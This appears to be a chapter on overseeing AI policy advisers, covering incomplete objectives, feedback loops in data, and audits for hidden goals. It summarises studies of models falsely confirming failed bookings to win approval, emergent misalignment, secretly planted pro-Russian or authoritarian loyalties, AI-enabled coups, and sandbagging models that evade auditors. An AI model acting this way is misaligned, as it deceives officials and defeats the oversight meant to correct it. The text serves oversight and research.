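This simulated economy has no politics. The workers cannot vote, publish a complaint or form a party, and the tax authority knows every income without monitoring anyone. Changing the weights in the objective would not make it account for freedom, because the simulation does not represent freedom. If a ministry used a model like this to compare real taxes, a tax that required monitoring every payment would appear not to reduce privacy. An overseer should therefore examine what the adviser's model of society includes as well as what its objective rewards.

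In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind chose a different kind of objective. They trained an AI system to design a rule for sharing money that would win people's votes. Several thousand people played an online game in groups of four. They began with unequal sums of money and decided how much to put into a common fund, which grew and paid money back to them under a sharing rule. After trying two rules, they voted for one. The researchers trained the system using simulated players that imitated human ones. Its rule partly made up for the unequal start and returned very little to people who contributed only a small part of what they had. A majority preferred it to rules such as equal shares for all.

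Votes have an advantage over a formula because voters can punish the omission of something the designers never thought of. But these players could judge only what happened to them in a short game. They could not organise an opposition or change the voting system, and the minority had no protected rights. Koster and colleagues warned of a tyranny of the majority and said they were not proposing government by AI.

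In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (2025), Koster and colleagues trained a system to maximise the players' total return in a game where people receive resources and decide how much to give back. The system was more generous when resources were plentiful, and it temporarily gave less to people who had not reciprocated. This produced a large and more equal surplus. After studying the system's behaviour, the researchers wrote a similar rule that they could explain, which the players preferred. This suggests that the players cared about something besides their earnings, which the objective left out and the researchers could learn only by asking them.

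*LLM Economist* (2025), by Seth Karten and colleagues, uses up to 100 language-model agents as workers, with incomes and backgrounds that follow American census statistics. Another language model proposes the taxes. Its proposals led to higher total welfare than the Saez formula, and letting the simulated workers vote periodically improved the results further. Since the voters were software, their votes are weak evidence of what citizens would accept.

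### Does freedom protect itself through its results?

The strongest counterargument is that the objective may not need to include freedom, because freedom improves the outcomes it already includes. Newspapers expose corruption and elections remove incompetent governments. An adviser that was accurate enough would predict that repression makes a country poorer and would recommend against it.

There is serious evidence for part of this. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and estimated that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20 per cent over 25 years. Countries often become democratic after an economic slump, so comparing income before and after could make an ordinary recovery look like an effect of democracy. The economists therefore adjusted for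 each country's recent income and its lasting differences from other countries. They also ran a separate analysis based on how democracy spreads through a region in waves.

Julia Ruiz Pozuelo, Amy Slipowitz and Guillermo Vuletin had come to the opposite conclusion in *Democracy Does Not Cause Growth* (2016). They asked 165 specialists why particular countries had become democratic, excluded the transitions that economic turmoil had helped cause, and found no effect on growth from the rest. Markus Eberhardt, in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness* (2022), let the effect differ from country to country and found a positive but smaller average. Democracy more likely than not helps growth, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

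Even the full 20 per cent might not protect freedom from an adviser. Spread evenly, it comes to about 0.7 per cent a year, or 3 per cent over a four-year term, which operators could easily miss among ordinary economic ups and downs. Judging the adviser over a longer period would help, but could also lead it to favour actions that give it more options. In the simple case that Turner and colleagues work through, an agent that cares only about its next reward has no general tendency to do this, but the tendency appears when later rewards count too.

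The estimate is also an average over whole political systems, while an adviser chooses among particular measures. Suppose 80 of 100 possible restrictions would slow growth and the other 20 would speed it up by similar amounts. Restrictions would then be bad for growth on average, but the more accurately an adviser predicts their effects, the more reliably it will recommend the 20 that speed growth up.

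Finally, if freedom counts only for its results, the advice will protect it only up to the point where more freedom stops improving those results. Suppose that in the 12-unit example income also depends on freedom, and doubling freedom raises income by about 15 per cent. Advice that maximises safety and income then settles at about 1.1 units of freedom instead of driving it toward zero, but people who also value freedom for its own sake would choose 4.5. The reply is therefore right that an omitted good need not collapse if it supports the measured ones, but people can still end up with far less of it than they want.

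### Comparing the remedies

The obvious remedy is to add freedom to the objective, and even a rough weight helps a lot. If the objective in the original example gives freedom half its proper weight, the adviser settles at 2.4 units and true value is 4.01, close to the best possible 4.16. With a tenth of the proper weight, it settles at 0.57 units and true value is 2.93, which is poor but far better than the result of leaving freedom out.

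Measurement is the harder part. An index of press freedom that counts newspapers would let an adviser keep newspapers open while they lost their independence, so the index can also leave out something important. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares objectives to contracts, which are routinely incomplete because foreseeing and writing down every case would be impossible or too expensive. People who write contracts sometimes plan from the start to renegotiate when they know more, and operators could plan to revise an objective in the same way.

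Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly revising the objective can work. At each interval, the person rewrites it to name the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. When freedom has fallen to 2 and safety has risen to 5, a small increase in freedom is worth two and a half times as much as the same increase in safety, so the objective must include freedom. The proof requires that the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

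A NeurIPS referee pointed out in a published report that to know which attributes matter most, the person must already know her true utility, and then she could simply give that to the machine. This is somewhat less of a problem in politics, because people can often tell that they miss something without being able to say exactly how much they value everything else. Somebody still has to hear them, which is less likely if the adviser's measures have made them afraid to complain.

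Operators can also treat rights as constraints, which make certain recommendations impossible in Wiener's sense, not just unlikely. If postponing an election only lowers the adviser's score, a large enough fall in crime can make up for it, so operators can forbid the adviser from recommending postponement at all. With a constraint, operators also don't have to work out how much income a unit of freedom is worth, since they only need to set a minimum level of freedom.

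In the example, a floor of 4 units of freedom gives the best possible result, and a floor of 2 gives a true value of 3.91. In both cases the adviser recommends reducing freedom to the floor, because anything above it can still be put to other uses. Under an optimising adviser, a legal minimum may become the normal condition, although lawmakers often expect people to experience it rarely. Lawmakers should therefore set it at a level they would be content to live with.

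Constraints can be incomplete too. A rule against cancelling elections does not cover a registration fee that keeps opposition candidates off the ballot. Many rights have exceptions for emergencies, so declaring an emergency could allow many high-scoring measures that would otherwise be forbidden. Operators can reduce this risk by forbidding the adviser to recommend using these exceptions.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a much broader constraint that holds every omitted attribute at its present level. In their model, any increase in a suitable objective is then a real improvement. But a referee observed that a machine under this rule would have to keep cutting a growing tree to hold its height constant. Similarly, an adviser that applied the rule to the press would have to prevent new newspapers. A right avoids this problem because it sets a minimum and leaves people free to rise above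 it.

Stopping the optimisation early works even against omissions that nobody has thought of. Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, optimising an objective by the right amount can improve on the starting point, even if the objective contains very little information about what people want. In the example, a country that starts with 8 units of freedom should stop at 4, when it has gained 63 per cent of the available measured improvement.

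The theorem shows that a good stopping point exists, but operators who watch only the objective cannot tell where it is. They could limit how much the adviser may recommend changing in a year, or make new measures expire unless parliament renews them. These limits prevent some real gains in safety and income. They are also hard to defend politically, because a minister would have to refuse further measures while the official figures were still improving.

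The example has so far assumed that a society has a single true value, and public choice of the objective addresses that assumption. Someone who gives freedom three times the weight of safety or income would want 7.2 of the 12 units to go to freedom, while someone who gives it a tenth of their weight would want 0.57. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, argues that decisions by AI systems almost always create winners and losers, so judging them means weighing some people's gains against others' losses. He concludes that the public should democratically control the objectives, along with the data and computers that the systems need. Kasy (2025), in *The Means of Prediction*, adds that when AI does harm, it is usually because its objective suits the people who control these resources, not because the system optimised badly.

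This diagnosis fits deliberate misuse better than unintended drift, since a ministry may leave press freedom out of an objective without gaining anything by it. The remedy, public debate, is useful in both cases. Journalists, minorities and opposition parties are most likely to notice that an objective leaves out something they depend on, and a debate lets them say so before the system makes its first recommendation.

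A majority may still choose an objective that ignores the rights of a minority. Public choice also depends on free elections and a free press, which an incomplete objective can weaken, so a public that has chosen badly may be unable to choose again. The institutions that let people change the objective therefore have the strongest claim to protection as fixed constraints, while the public can set the weights of most other goods and revise them regularly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly say that their own proposal for revising the objective works only if the machine does not hinder the people who revise it.

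## Check whether the advice alters the data it is judged by

Even if operators gave freedom the right weight in the adviser's objective, they would need data on how much freedom people had. The policies the adviser recommends can change those data.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, introduced the term performative prediction in 2020 for a prediction that influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank expects a loan applicant to default and charges him a high interest rate, which makes him more likely to default. If he does, the forecast looks correct. Here the reaction to the prediction makes it look accurate, whereas Dubarle thought people's reactions would make prediction unstable.

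*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes this from Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure becomes unreliable once people make it a target. The bank's forecast can come true without anyone trying to manipulate a figure. The resulting data may also look normal. Perdomo points out that when a forecaster shapes outcomes until they match his forecasts, an observer may conclude that he is very good at forecasting and has no influence on the outcomes.

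### When retraining settles on a bad result

Operators usually deal with shifting data by retraining the system on the latest figures. If they keep doing this, the system may settle into the echo chamber mentioned earlier, which researchers call a stable point. At a stable point, no other settings would have a lower average error on the data that appear when the current settings are in use, so retraining changes nothing. To find the best settings, however, operators would have to judge each alternative on the data it would produce.

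Hardt, Mendler-Dünner and their co-authors proved that retraining leads to a stable point if people react mildly enough and the measure of error has a suitable shape. Under similar conditions, the stable point is also within a certain distance of the best one. But in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) showed that this distance can be too large to guarantee anything. They constructed a case in which retraining leads straight to the only stable point, which is the worst possible result.

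Their mathematics applies to an invented ministry that holds public hearings on a scale from 0 to 1. Attendance is 0.8 times the scale, because people lose interest when hearings become rare. The benefit is the scale times the attendance, and the cost is half the square of the scale. At full scale, the net benefit is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.30. An adviser that takes attendance as fixed calculates that cutting the scale to 0.8 would raise the net benefit to 0.32, so it recommends the cut. Attendance then falls to 0.64 and the net benefit to 0.19. On the new figures, a further cut to 0.64 looks like a small improvement, but it lowers the net benefit to 0.12.

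The process ends with no hearings and no benefit, although the ministry would have done best to leave the hearings as they were. This result is stable because nobody attends, so the ministry sees no reason in the data to hold a hearing. If attendance had been only 0.4 times the scale, hearings would have cost more than they were worth at any scale, and the same process would have ended at the best result. Reaching a stable point therefore doesn't show whether the advice was good or bad.

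The adviser's mistake is easiest to see early. It forecast 0.32 after the first cut, but the result was 0.19. The errors shrink as the hearings become fewer, and the final forecast is exactly right. An overseer who keeps the early forecasts can see that every one was too optimistic, but one who arrives late will see only an excellent recent record.

### Police records that confirm the patrols

Police find crime mostly where they look for it. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models an officer who visits one of two neighbourhoods each day. An urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in the first neighbourhood and a black ball for each one in the second. The officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the matching neighbourhood. If he finds a crime there, he adds another ball of that colour.

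If he is equally likely to find crime in both places, the share of his visits that each one gets settles at a random level that depends on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start, so he never learns that the neighbourhoods are the same. If his chance of finding crime is 10 per cent in one and 11 per cent in the other, he eventually spends all his time in the second. When he divides his visits evenly, the second neighbourhood gets 11 of every 21 new balls, so he goes there slightly more often, and its share of new balls grows again.

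The researchers also used estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, to simulate two areas whose true rates would justify sending 56.7 per cent of patrols to the first. The urn model ended up sending all of them there. Reports from residents reduce the error, because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. If reports and police discoveries have equal weight, the researchers' formula sends about 60 per cent of patrols to the first area. But the formula assumes that residents report crime at its true rate. People who are afraid of the police may stop reporting, which would make the reports unreliable too.

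Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that discards a larger share of the incidents found in heavily patrolled areas. If 900 patrols visit one area and 100 visit another, and each patrol has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime, the police will record 90 crimes in the first and 10 in the second. Keeping a tenth of the first group and nine tenths of the second leaves 9 of each, which reflects the equal rates. In simulation, this correction brought the forecasts of PredPol, a commercial policing program, close to the true rates on average. It works only if the police keep a record of where they looked, and it provides no information about places they never visited.

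These results come from a model and simulations, so they show how a feedback loop can arise but not how many police forces have one. The same process could affect an AI policy adviser through the laws it recommends. Suppose it recommends requiring permits for large gatherings, and the law is passed. A large vigil held without a permit is now an offence, so recorded offences rise. If the adviser treats recorded offences as a sign of disorder, it then has reason to recommend more policing.

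### Changing what people want

A system rewarded for satisfying people can give them what they want, or it can change what they want to something easier to supply. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated software that chooses which content people see. One version optimised for long-run engagement and another only for the next choice. The long-run version scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for the other. But when the researchers valued the same content by users' initial preferences, the long-run version scored −0.08, against 1.99.

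The researchers then trained a long-run version that was also scored by users' initial preferences and by the preferences they would have developed if they had seen random content. Engagement fell to 5.28, but value measured by initial preferences rose to 6.21. The simulation made users with certain tastes more predictable, which rewarded the software for moving people toward those tastes. It therefore shows that a system may shift people's tastes when doing so is rewarded, but not how often real people's tastes would create such a reward.

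Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a simpler case. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, so showing him the first one lowers the system's score by 100 points. It also turns him into a believer, and each later one raises the score by 100. Over three or more rounds, a system that adds up his satisfaction at each moment does best by converting him. Judging everything by his original wishes would prevent this, but if he had started as a believer, the system would try to keep him one. The paper compares eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each one either allows objectionable influence or is so cautious that it often recommends doing nothing.

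An adviser rewarded for public satisfaction with hospitals could recommend shorter waiting times. It could also recommend that the government stop publishing comparisons with hospitals abroad, so that people expect less. They would then honestly report being satisfied.

A change in preferences is not always harmful. Smokers may resent a ban on smoking in restaurants and later be glad of it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that telling a different story about the same mathematics can make the influence seem welcome. An overseer therefore has to find out how people changed their minds, especially whether they could still hear the case against the policy at the time.

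Newer experiments show that language models can learn to influence the people who rate them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by rewarding it for approval from simulated users. When a booking tool failed and users could not see the failure, the model learned to falsely confirm their bookings. In political conversations, it learned to agree with even extreme opinions. In conversations resembling therapy, the researchers made only 2 per cent of the simulated users easy to influence, and the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice.

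Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change. Mixing in safety training improved the test scores but removed little of the harmful behaviour. When the researchers filtered out harmful conversations, the false confirmations stopped, but the model learned to talk users out of booking.

Other language models played the users, so the experiment does not measure how real officials would respond. Still, a ministry that trains its adviser on officials' approval gives it an incentive similar to the one in the experiment. If 2 officials in 100 are easy to persuade, average ratings may show nothing wrong. The ministry can avoid training on approval, or at least have several officials separately ask the adviser the same question and compare its answers.

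### Hiding what people want

People can also keep their opinions but stop expressing them. If 400 of 1,000 people oppose a policy and say so, and the rest approve, a survey will show 60 per cent approval. If the government then expands monitoring and half of the opponents become afraid to object, a survey that counts everyone who does not object as approving will show 80 per cent, though nobody has changed their mind. Leaving out the 200 silent people would still raise approval to 75 per cent, because 600 of the remaining 800 approve.

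A list experiment can detect this. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups. One group reads four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and each person reports only how many apply to them. The other group does the same with those four statements plus "I oppose the policy". Someone who answers "three" has not revealed which three. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, the extra statement has added 0.4 per person, which implies that 40 per cent oppose the policy. The direct survey found only 20 per cent, so half of the opposition is hidden.

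The method needs large samples. If people's answers have a standard deviation of about 1, two groups of 500 give a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Opposition could then be anywhere from 28 to 52 per cent, which is enough to cast doubt on the official 20 per cent but too imprecise to track small changes. Researchers should also choose harmless statements that rarely all apply to the same person, because an opponent to whom all four apply would have to answer "five" and so reveal his opposition.

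Hidden opposition can be small even under an authoritarian government. In *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, Timothy Frye and colleagues (2017) ran list experiments in Russia in early 2015, asking people how many political figures on a list they supported. The results implied that about 80 per cent supported Vladimir Putin, within 10 percentage points of the share who said so when asked directly. When the researchers repeated the experiments in 2020 and 2021, the lists implied lower support than direct questions did, but they warned that the method might have caused some of the difference.

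The 2015 result means an overseer should not assume that high approval in a repressive country is false. But a list experiment measures the opinions people hold, including any they got from state television, so the result does not show that they formed those opinions freely. The method can detect the frightened opponents in the example but not the hospital patients who have learned to expect less.

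### Repression and the ruler's own information

Rulers who frighten people also lose information. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. Putkaradze (2024), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, models a ruler who wants the country to follow a plan but depends on his advisers to tell him how far it has departed from it. In the simplest version, v is the true departure from the plan and e is the part that the advisers conceal, so the ruler sees v − e. The departure changes according to

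dv = −α(v − e) dt + σ dW,

where α is the strength of the ruler's correction and the last term stands for random shocks such as bad weather. Apart from these shocks, the correction stops when v = e. If advisers hide a grain shortage of 15 million tonnes, the ruler will stop trying to fix it while 15 million tonnes are still missing.

In the main model, the deception never decreases, because an adviser who suddenly told the truth would have to explain why things had become worse. The ruler governs effectively for a few months to a year. Conditions then deteriorate over many years while he still thinks the government is doing a reasonable job. Putkaradze compares the model with Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940. However, the decline results largely from the assumption that deception never decreases, and the system is more stable when advisers can sometimes reduce their deception.

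An AI adviser's data come from officials and citizens who have something to lose. If a local official exaggerates the harvest, even an honest system will pass on the exaggeration. A ruler might still expect the system to be more honest than his ministers because it has no job to lose. Monitoring private messages might reveal what people really think, but only until they learn about the monitoring and become more careful.

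Repression is more likely to hide a drift toward authoritarian rule from operators than to expose it, at least for the first few years. Bad information could expose the drift if it caused failures that nobody could hide, such as empty shops. But courts can lose their independence without any shortages, and serious material failures may appear only after voters have lost the power to remove the government.

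An overseer has the best chance of noticing early on, while some sources are still reliable enough to contradict the others. If approval rises from 60 to 80 per cent soon after the government expands monitoring, but the opposition does just as well as before in secret ballots, the overseer should suspect that people are afraid to answer the survey.

### Independent data and comparison areas

For every figure used to judge the adviser, an overseer can ask whether a recommended measure could change the figure without changing what it measures. Reported crime fails this test because it falls when victims are afraid to report. Hospital admissions for assault are harder to influence, though injured people may avoid hospitals that share records with the police. Since the adviser can influence most figures to some degree, the overseer should use several with different weaknesses and begin collecting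 them before the first measure takes effect. Operators should also keep these figures out of the adviser's objective and training data, so that it isn't rewarded for changing them.

Operators can also pick some districts where officials will not follow the advice. They should pick these at random, because districts that volunteer to follow it may already be improving. If theft falls by 12 per cent in the districts that follow the advice and by 10 per cent in the other districts, the advice probably accounts for about 2 percentage points of the fall.

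A comparison area does not help if the recommended measures distort the data. In the earlier example, this could happen if the government expanded monitoring only in the districts that follow the advice.

| Districts | Approval before | Approval after, direct survey | Approval after, list experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the advice | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Do not follow it | 60% | 60% | 60% |

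The direct survey shows an apparent gain of 20 percentage points from the adviser's advice, and the comparison areas make that gain look more convincing. But the list experiment shows no gain, so an overseer needs both comparison areas and independent data.

Comparison areas can also show how people react to a policy, which the adviser in the hearings example never learned. Miller and colleagues recommend estimating this reaction first and using the estimate to choose the policy. If some districts had kept full hearings while others cut them by half, the ministry would have found a net benefit of 0.30 in the first group and 0.075 in the second, and could then have stopped making cuts.

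Operators may want to simulate the effects of the advice before any district tries it. Carroll and colleagues (2022) tested this approach by training a model of users on past behaviour. The model correctly ranked a recommender that shifted users' preferences below one trained to avoid this, but it gave the harmful recommender a combined score of 8.91 when the true score was 6.33. A simulation may therefore identify the worse policy but underestimate how bad it is.

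Districts also affect each other, which makes comparisons between them less reliable. Thieves may move to the next town, and people in a comparison area may become cautious because they have heard about monitoring elsewhere. Many of the measures that could do most to bring about authoritarian rule are national, and these are harder still to test, because a press law or a postponed election applies everywhere at once. Operators can then compare the country only with its own past or with similar countries, which is much weaker evidence.

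## Test the system for a goal its operators did not choose

An adviser can do harm without a hidden goal, but one with a hidden goal might pass every check on its objective and its data. An overseer has to test the system itself to look for such a goal.

One sign of a hidden goal is that the advice keeps serving the same end, which the operators did not choose, when circumstances change. Suppose an adviser recommends requiring permits for large gatherings, and parliament rejects the proposal. If the adviser only aims to reduce reported crime, it will recommend another way to do that, perhaps street lighting. But an adviser with a hidden goal of weakening the opposition will look for another way to weaken it, such as higher registration fees for parties, even if the fees have no effect on crime.

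### Training that rewards the wrong thing

Developers train a model partly by scoring its answers and strengthening whatever produced the high scores, which can include habits that nobody intended. Suppose a government trains its adviser on 1,000 past decisions, and in 980 of them the option that reduced crime the most also gave the interior ministry more power. A system that had learned to favour the ministry's power would still pick the option that reduced crime the most 98 per cent of the time, so its developers might think it was working well. They could discover what it had learned only from the other 20 cases. An overseer should therefore collect many more cases in which the official objective and a suspected goal would lead to different choices.

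In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model that learned to confirm failed bookings picked up this kind of habit from users' approval. Rewards can also have much broader effects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model, for insecure code or for inaccurate answers about health, law or car maintenance. As training went on, the model increasingly gave malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions. The reward was only a number, so the model could not have copied these answers from it. The researchers suggest that training drew on something already present in the model. A model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly malicious, but it deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often.

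### Narrow training with wide effects

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this kind of spread in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. *Nature* published their work in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on a small set of 6,000 examples that each paired a request for code with code that had a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, while a version fine-tuned on secure code did not.

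Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate of such answers depended heavily on the questions. It was 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards for their interesting results, but 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate, because picking questions by their answers inflates the rate.

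One question was what the model would do as ruler of the world, and some of its answers across the test expressed a willingness to kill people or an ambition to take over the world. But the rates count all malicious answers together, so they do not measure how often its answers favoured authoritarian rule. An official would also find it much harder to recognise this tendency in a measured recommendation to extend an emergency law than in an open call for world domination, and Betley and colleagues did not set out to look for such recommendations.

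The effect varies widely between models. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on 12 open models, training each one twice. Two models showed the effect both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Three more showed it once. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a decline in all four models it covers, two from OpenAI and two very large ones from the Chinese company Alibaba. In a smaller Alibaba model, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a rate of 2.1 per cent after training on insecure code and about zero after training on secure code. A government that chooses a large model for its better advice may therefore get one that is more prone to this problem.

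Later work offers an explanation based on personas, the characters a model can imitate. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. One feature, which they named the toxic persona, was active in every affected model. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the affected models suppressed such answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar features in four open models to web pages about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds evidence that the persona exists in the model before fine-tuning.

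Schreiber and Goldstein instead emphasise overtraining. They found that the models learned to write insecure code before they became malicious. In five of the seven training runs in which models became malicious, stopping early prevented this and preserved at least 90 per cent of the new skill. Their explanation concerns when the model changes, so it is compatible with the earlier one, which concerns what changes inside it.

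A ministry could run into this problem by fine-tuning a general model on its own policy briefs. Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and subtle errors are the kind a ministry would miss in its training data. But a language model wrote most of their examples. Data written by people caused broad misalignment only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or fine-tuning had made it slightly incoherent. An archive of real briefs may therefore be safer than thousands of briefs generated by a model.

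The ministry should keep a copy of the model from before fine-tuning and ask both versions the same questions, including political questions unrelated to the training. Checking that the new version still refuses dangerous requests is not enough. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that a model can keep refusing these requests while its answers to open questions get worse. If the ministry finds a problem early, it may be able to fix it with little data, since 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment in the model that Wang and colleagues had trained on insecure code.

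### Planted loyalties

Someone could also deliberately give the system a loyalty and hide it from the operators. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. A summary by Forethought, the research group behind the report, lists three things that would make this easier. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them alone, AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. Forethought thinks the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and that even established democracies are at risk.

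This argument is about future systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategic planning and cyber attack. A loyal policy adviser could be much less capable, because it would only have to slant the advice that officials act on.

An experiment has shown that developers can plant such a slant with ordinary training methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to subtly favor Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned this from 3,000 sample conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others from 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaved this way. Further training made them less likely to admit it. The experiment is not evidence that anyone has done this to a government's adviser.

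Someone may be able to plant a loyalty in a model without training it. In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) gave 17 models a system prompt (a standing instruction that users normally do not see) that told them to secretly promote authoritarian views. Fifteen became more authoritarian. The exceptions were Claude Haiku 4.5, from the American company Anthropic, and YandexGPT 5, from Russia. An overseer should therefore read every standing instruction the adviser receives and check regularly that nobody has changed it. This takes far less work than searching the model's internal activity for a loyalty.

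Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies audit their systems for secret loyalties and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Two providers are unlikely to have planted the same loyalty, so officials could give both providers' systems the same brief and investigate any sharp differences in their advice. This comparison would not reveal a leaning that both systems learned from similar training data.

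### What models favour politically

Researchers have begun to measure authoritarian leanings in AI models. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2025) used three measures to test eight models from the United States, China and France in English and Mandarin.

For the first, the models rated their agreement with 30 statements from the F-scale, a questionnaire that psychologists published in 1950 to measure authoritarian attitudes. One statement is "An insult to our honor should always be punished." Scores run from 1 to 6, with a midpoint of 3.5. In English, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest average, 1.89. All eight models scored higher in Mandarin, but the difference was statistically significant for only four. Llama 4 Maverick reached 3.86 in Mandarin, about the same as the average for people in the 1950s.

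The second measure used 39 questions adapted from opinion polls, such as whether the model approved of a leader's handling of the economy. The researchers asked these questions about the leaders of 197 countries and converted the answers to a scale from −1 (complete disapproval) to +1 (complete approval). The table gives the average scores of four of the models.

| Model | Authoritarian leaders, English | Democratic leaders, English | Authoritarian leaders, Mandarin | Democratic leaders, Mandarin |
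|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.15 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.21 | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

All eight models rated democratic leaders more favourably than authoritarian ones in both languages, but for six of them the gap was smaller in Mandarin. Ministral-8B rated both kinds of leader much more favourably in Mandarin, so part of the difference between languages may come from a general tendency to give favourable answers in that language.

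For the third measure, the researchers asked for role models of 222 nationalities without mentioning politics. On average, 38 per cent of the answers in English named political figures, and about 36 per cent of these figures were authoritarian. In Mandarin, the shares were 45 and 42 per cent. The authoritarian figures included Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad. The models may have taken "role model" to mean someone historically important, since they named fewer authoritarian figures, but still some, when given a definition that stressed good conduct.

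A government should therefore test its adviser in the language its officials use. The Emirati government can learn little from good scores in English about the advice it would get in Arabic.

### Why a questionnaire score does not predict advice

A policy adviser might have to compare three options for policing a demonstration, which is a different task from agreeing with a statement about discipline. Einwiller and colleagues tested whether models that did badly on questionnaires about authoritarian attitudes also did badly on tasks closer to an adviser's work. They used 15 questionnaires, first with fixed answer choices and then with open-ended answers. They also wrote 120 scenarios in which the model chose how to act, and took 1,000 realistic requests from an existing collection, such as one for a policy statement on Saudi Arabia's politics.

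All the models gave a substantial share of authoritarian answers to the questionnaires, but at most about 8 per cent of any model's responses to the realistic requests endorsed authoritarian views. The correlation between the fixed-answer scores and the realistic responses was 0.01, so a model's rank on one did not predict its rank on the other. The correlation with the realistic responses was 0.65 for free answers and 0.56 for the scenarios. This comparison included only 14 models, so the margins of error are very wide, and the first correlation could be anywhere from −0.47 to 0.61. An overseer has no good reason to rely on a questionnaire, although the study is too small to prove that questionnaires are useless.

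A low rate in realistic responses can also mislead if the judge is poor. The language models that judged the free answers caught only 38 per cent of the authoritarian ones and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the others. Einwiller and colleagues correct for this with

p = (q − f) / (t − f),

where q is the share of answers the judge flags, t is the share of authoritarian answers it catches, f is the share of other answers it wrongly flags, and p is the estimated true share. If this judge flagged 10 per cent of an adviser's answers, the estimate would be 0.07 / 0.35, or 20 per cent. An overseer who uses software to grade thousands of answers should first have people grade a sample, so that she can estimate t and f.

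Developers could train a model to pass a published questionnaire, or do so by accident because the questions are on the web. An adviser with a hidden goal might also answer the questions well to conceal it. Requests that resemble the adviser's real work make a better test. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) comes closer to this by having models predict votes on real parliamentary motions. It finds left-leaning or centrist tendencies and a bias against right-wing conservative parties. Such a bias is different from favouring authoritarian rule, which a party of the left or the right could introduce. But an adviser that consistently marked down one party's proposals would still give that party's opponents an unfair advantage.

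An overseer can test for a suspected goal by giving the adviser pairs of briefs that differ in one detail. Suppose she writes two versions of each of 100 briefs on whether to postpone local elections after a flood. In one version the governing party is ahead in the polls, and in the other it is behind. If the adviser recommends postponement 20 times in the first version and 60 times in the second, the party's prospects are affecting the advice. The test does not show why, since the adviser might have learned the pattern from past governments, but the operators would need to correct it either way. However, the overseer must already suspect something to know which detail to change.

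### Auditing for a goal nobody has guessed

Auditors try to find a model's goal without knowing in advance what it is. To measure how well audits work, researchers plant a goal in a model and see whether auditors can find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high rewards by cheating and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams of auditors found it. Success can depend on how much access auditors have to the model. In a study by Jordan Taylor and colleagues (2025), some models deliberately underperformed on tests, and auditors who could only question the models and read their answers failed to identify which ones were doing so.

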